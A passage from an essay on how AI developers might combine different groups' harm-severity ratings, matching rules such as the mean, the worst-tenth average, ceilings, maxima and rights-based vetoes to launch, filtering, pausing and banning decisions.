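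Personal settings suit sensitivities that a single rule for all users handles badly. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh cite estimates that 3% to 4% of adults meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder each year and that eating disorders affect about 9% of people. A platform that let every such group veto content for everyone would have little left, while one that used the mean would give these groups' distress almost no weight.

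Regional settings help only when people who share a view live in the same place. Among 100 people from the running example, if all six members of E live in a region with six members of A, the mean for X is 5.5 in that region and 2.6 elsewhere. A developer that uses the mean would then withhold the feature in that region and release it everywhere else. If E's members are spread evenly, the mean is 2.97 everywhere and regional settings change nothing. A region's majority could also choose a setting that harms a local minority, so each region still needs a rule for combining scores.

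Neither kind of setting works well when the harm comes from what other people see and do, as with the fake sacred markings. Members of a minority can hide false rumours about themselves from their own view, for example, but others who see the rumours may still attack them.

### Five decisions

The experiments above tested other kinds of choices, so this section matches rules to deployment decisions based on the arguments for each rule. These matches are not established findings.

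| Decision | Best-supported rule | Harm X | Harm Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking problems to fix | population-weighted mean | second (2.97) | first (4.8) |
| Setting a default content filter | average of the worst tenth | hidden by default (7.0) | shown by default (4.8) |
| Launching a feature | ceiling of 7 for every group, then the mean | withheld or redesigned | released |
| Pausing a live system for review | maximum, with a trigger at 7 | paused | stays on |
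| Prohibiting a use outright | veto only for a group whose rights the use violates | banned if E has such a right | not banned |

The mean has the best support for ranking problems to fix, because ranking by it puts work where total severity is highest. If repairs take different amounts of time, the developer can divide each problem's mean by the number of days its repair takes. If X takes one day and Y takes three, X scores 2.97 per day and Y scores 1.6, so X comes first.

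The main objection is that new problems like Y may keep arriving and prevent E's problem from ever reaching the top of the list. A developer could address this by reserving perhaps one day in ten for the harm with the highest group score. The mean would no longer be the best choice if X were irreversible. The mean would rank X first if each point on the scale turned out to multiply severity by more than about 1.8.

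A default content filter should give more weight to severe reactions if users can easily change it. People who don't mind the content need only a moment to turn the filter off. Without the filter, E's members would see the content before they found the setting. The maximum rule would hide too much, because almost any ordinary content is painful to some small group. The tail average is more selective. If 2% of people rate pregnancy announcements at 9 and everyone else rates them at 0, the average of the worst tenth is 1.8, which is low enough for the announcements to stay visible by default. The 2% can use personal filters.

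This rule is vulnerable to organised exaggeration, for example by a political group that wants to hide its opponents' posts. Asking a random sample of people instead of volunteers would reduce this risk. If data showed that hardly anyone changes the default, the default would in effect be the final decision for everyone. The case for using the mean would then be stronger, because the other 94% would lose much more than the moment it takes to change a setting.

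Before a launch, nobody relies on the feature yet and the developer can still redesign it, so applying a ceiling causes relatively little disruption. Harm X fails the ceiling because group E's score is 9. Harm Y passes it, and its mean score is below the action threshold. The most serious objection is that the ceiling doesn't account for what people would gain from the feature. Release would be the better choice if E's members could effectively opt out, if their score fell below 7 in a larger survey, or if other people would suffer a comparable harm without the feature.

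Someone must also set the ceiling. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI system agree on minimum requirements before development begins. For example, they might accept a system that filters job applications only if its bias is below a certain level. They could choose what to measure with a voting method that represents different groups, and set the numerical limits with medians, which resist exaggeration.

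A median limit can overlook a small minority. If 94% of people would accept an error rate of 5% and E's members would accept only 1%, the median is 5%. One safeguard is to require every group's error rate, not just the average rate, to meet the limit. This keeps extreme demands from setting the standard but still protects small groups from unusually bad results. Bachmann and colleagues' proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and they know of no earlier work on choosing the measures and limits together. They also note that people may disagree about whether a finished system meets the requirements.

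The maximum rule has the most support when the decision is whether to pause a live system, because a false alarm does limited damage. Similar reasoning underlies the EU's clinical-trial rules, under which a single suspicion is enough for a report. But users may already depend on the system, and a hostile group could trigger repeated pauses. A developer can limit the disruption by setting a deadline for the review and requiring new evidence for a second pause. If the system helps patients in emergencies or the review would take a year, the developer should investigate while the system keeps running, perhaps with the harmful function switched off.

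An outright ban needs the strongest justification because it takes a use away from everyone, including people it would help. A high severity score alone isn't enough. A ban is best justified when the use is vetoed by a group whose rights it violates, such as a community entitled to control its sacred markings. This rule's weakness is that a court, regulator or other body must decide who has such a right, and it may fail to recognise the group's claim.

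A ban would be unnecessary if a narrower measure, such as requiring the community's permission, prevented the harm. Bachmann and colleagues' approach could help because it requires separate approval for each use of a general-purpose system. Regulators could then prohibit an image generator from producing the markings without banning the generator itself.
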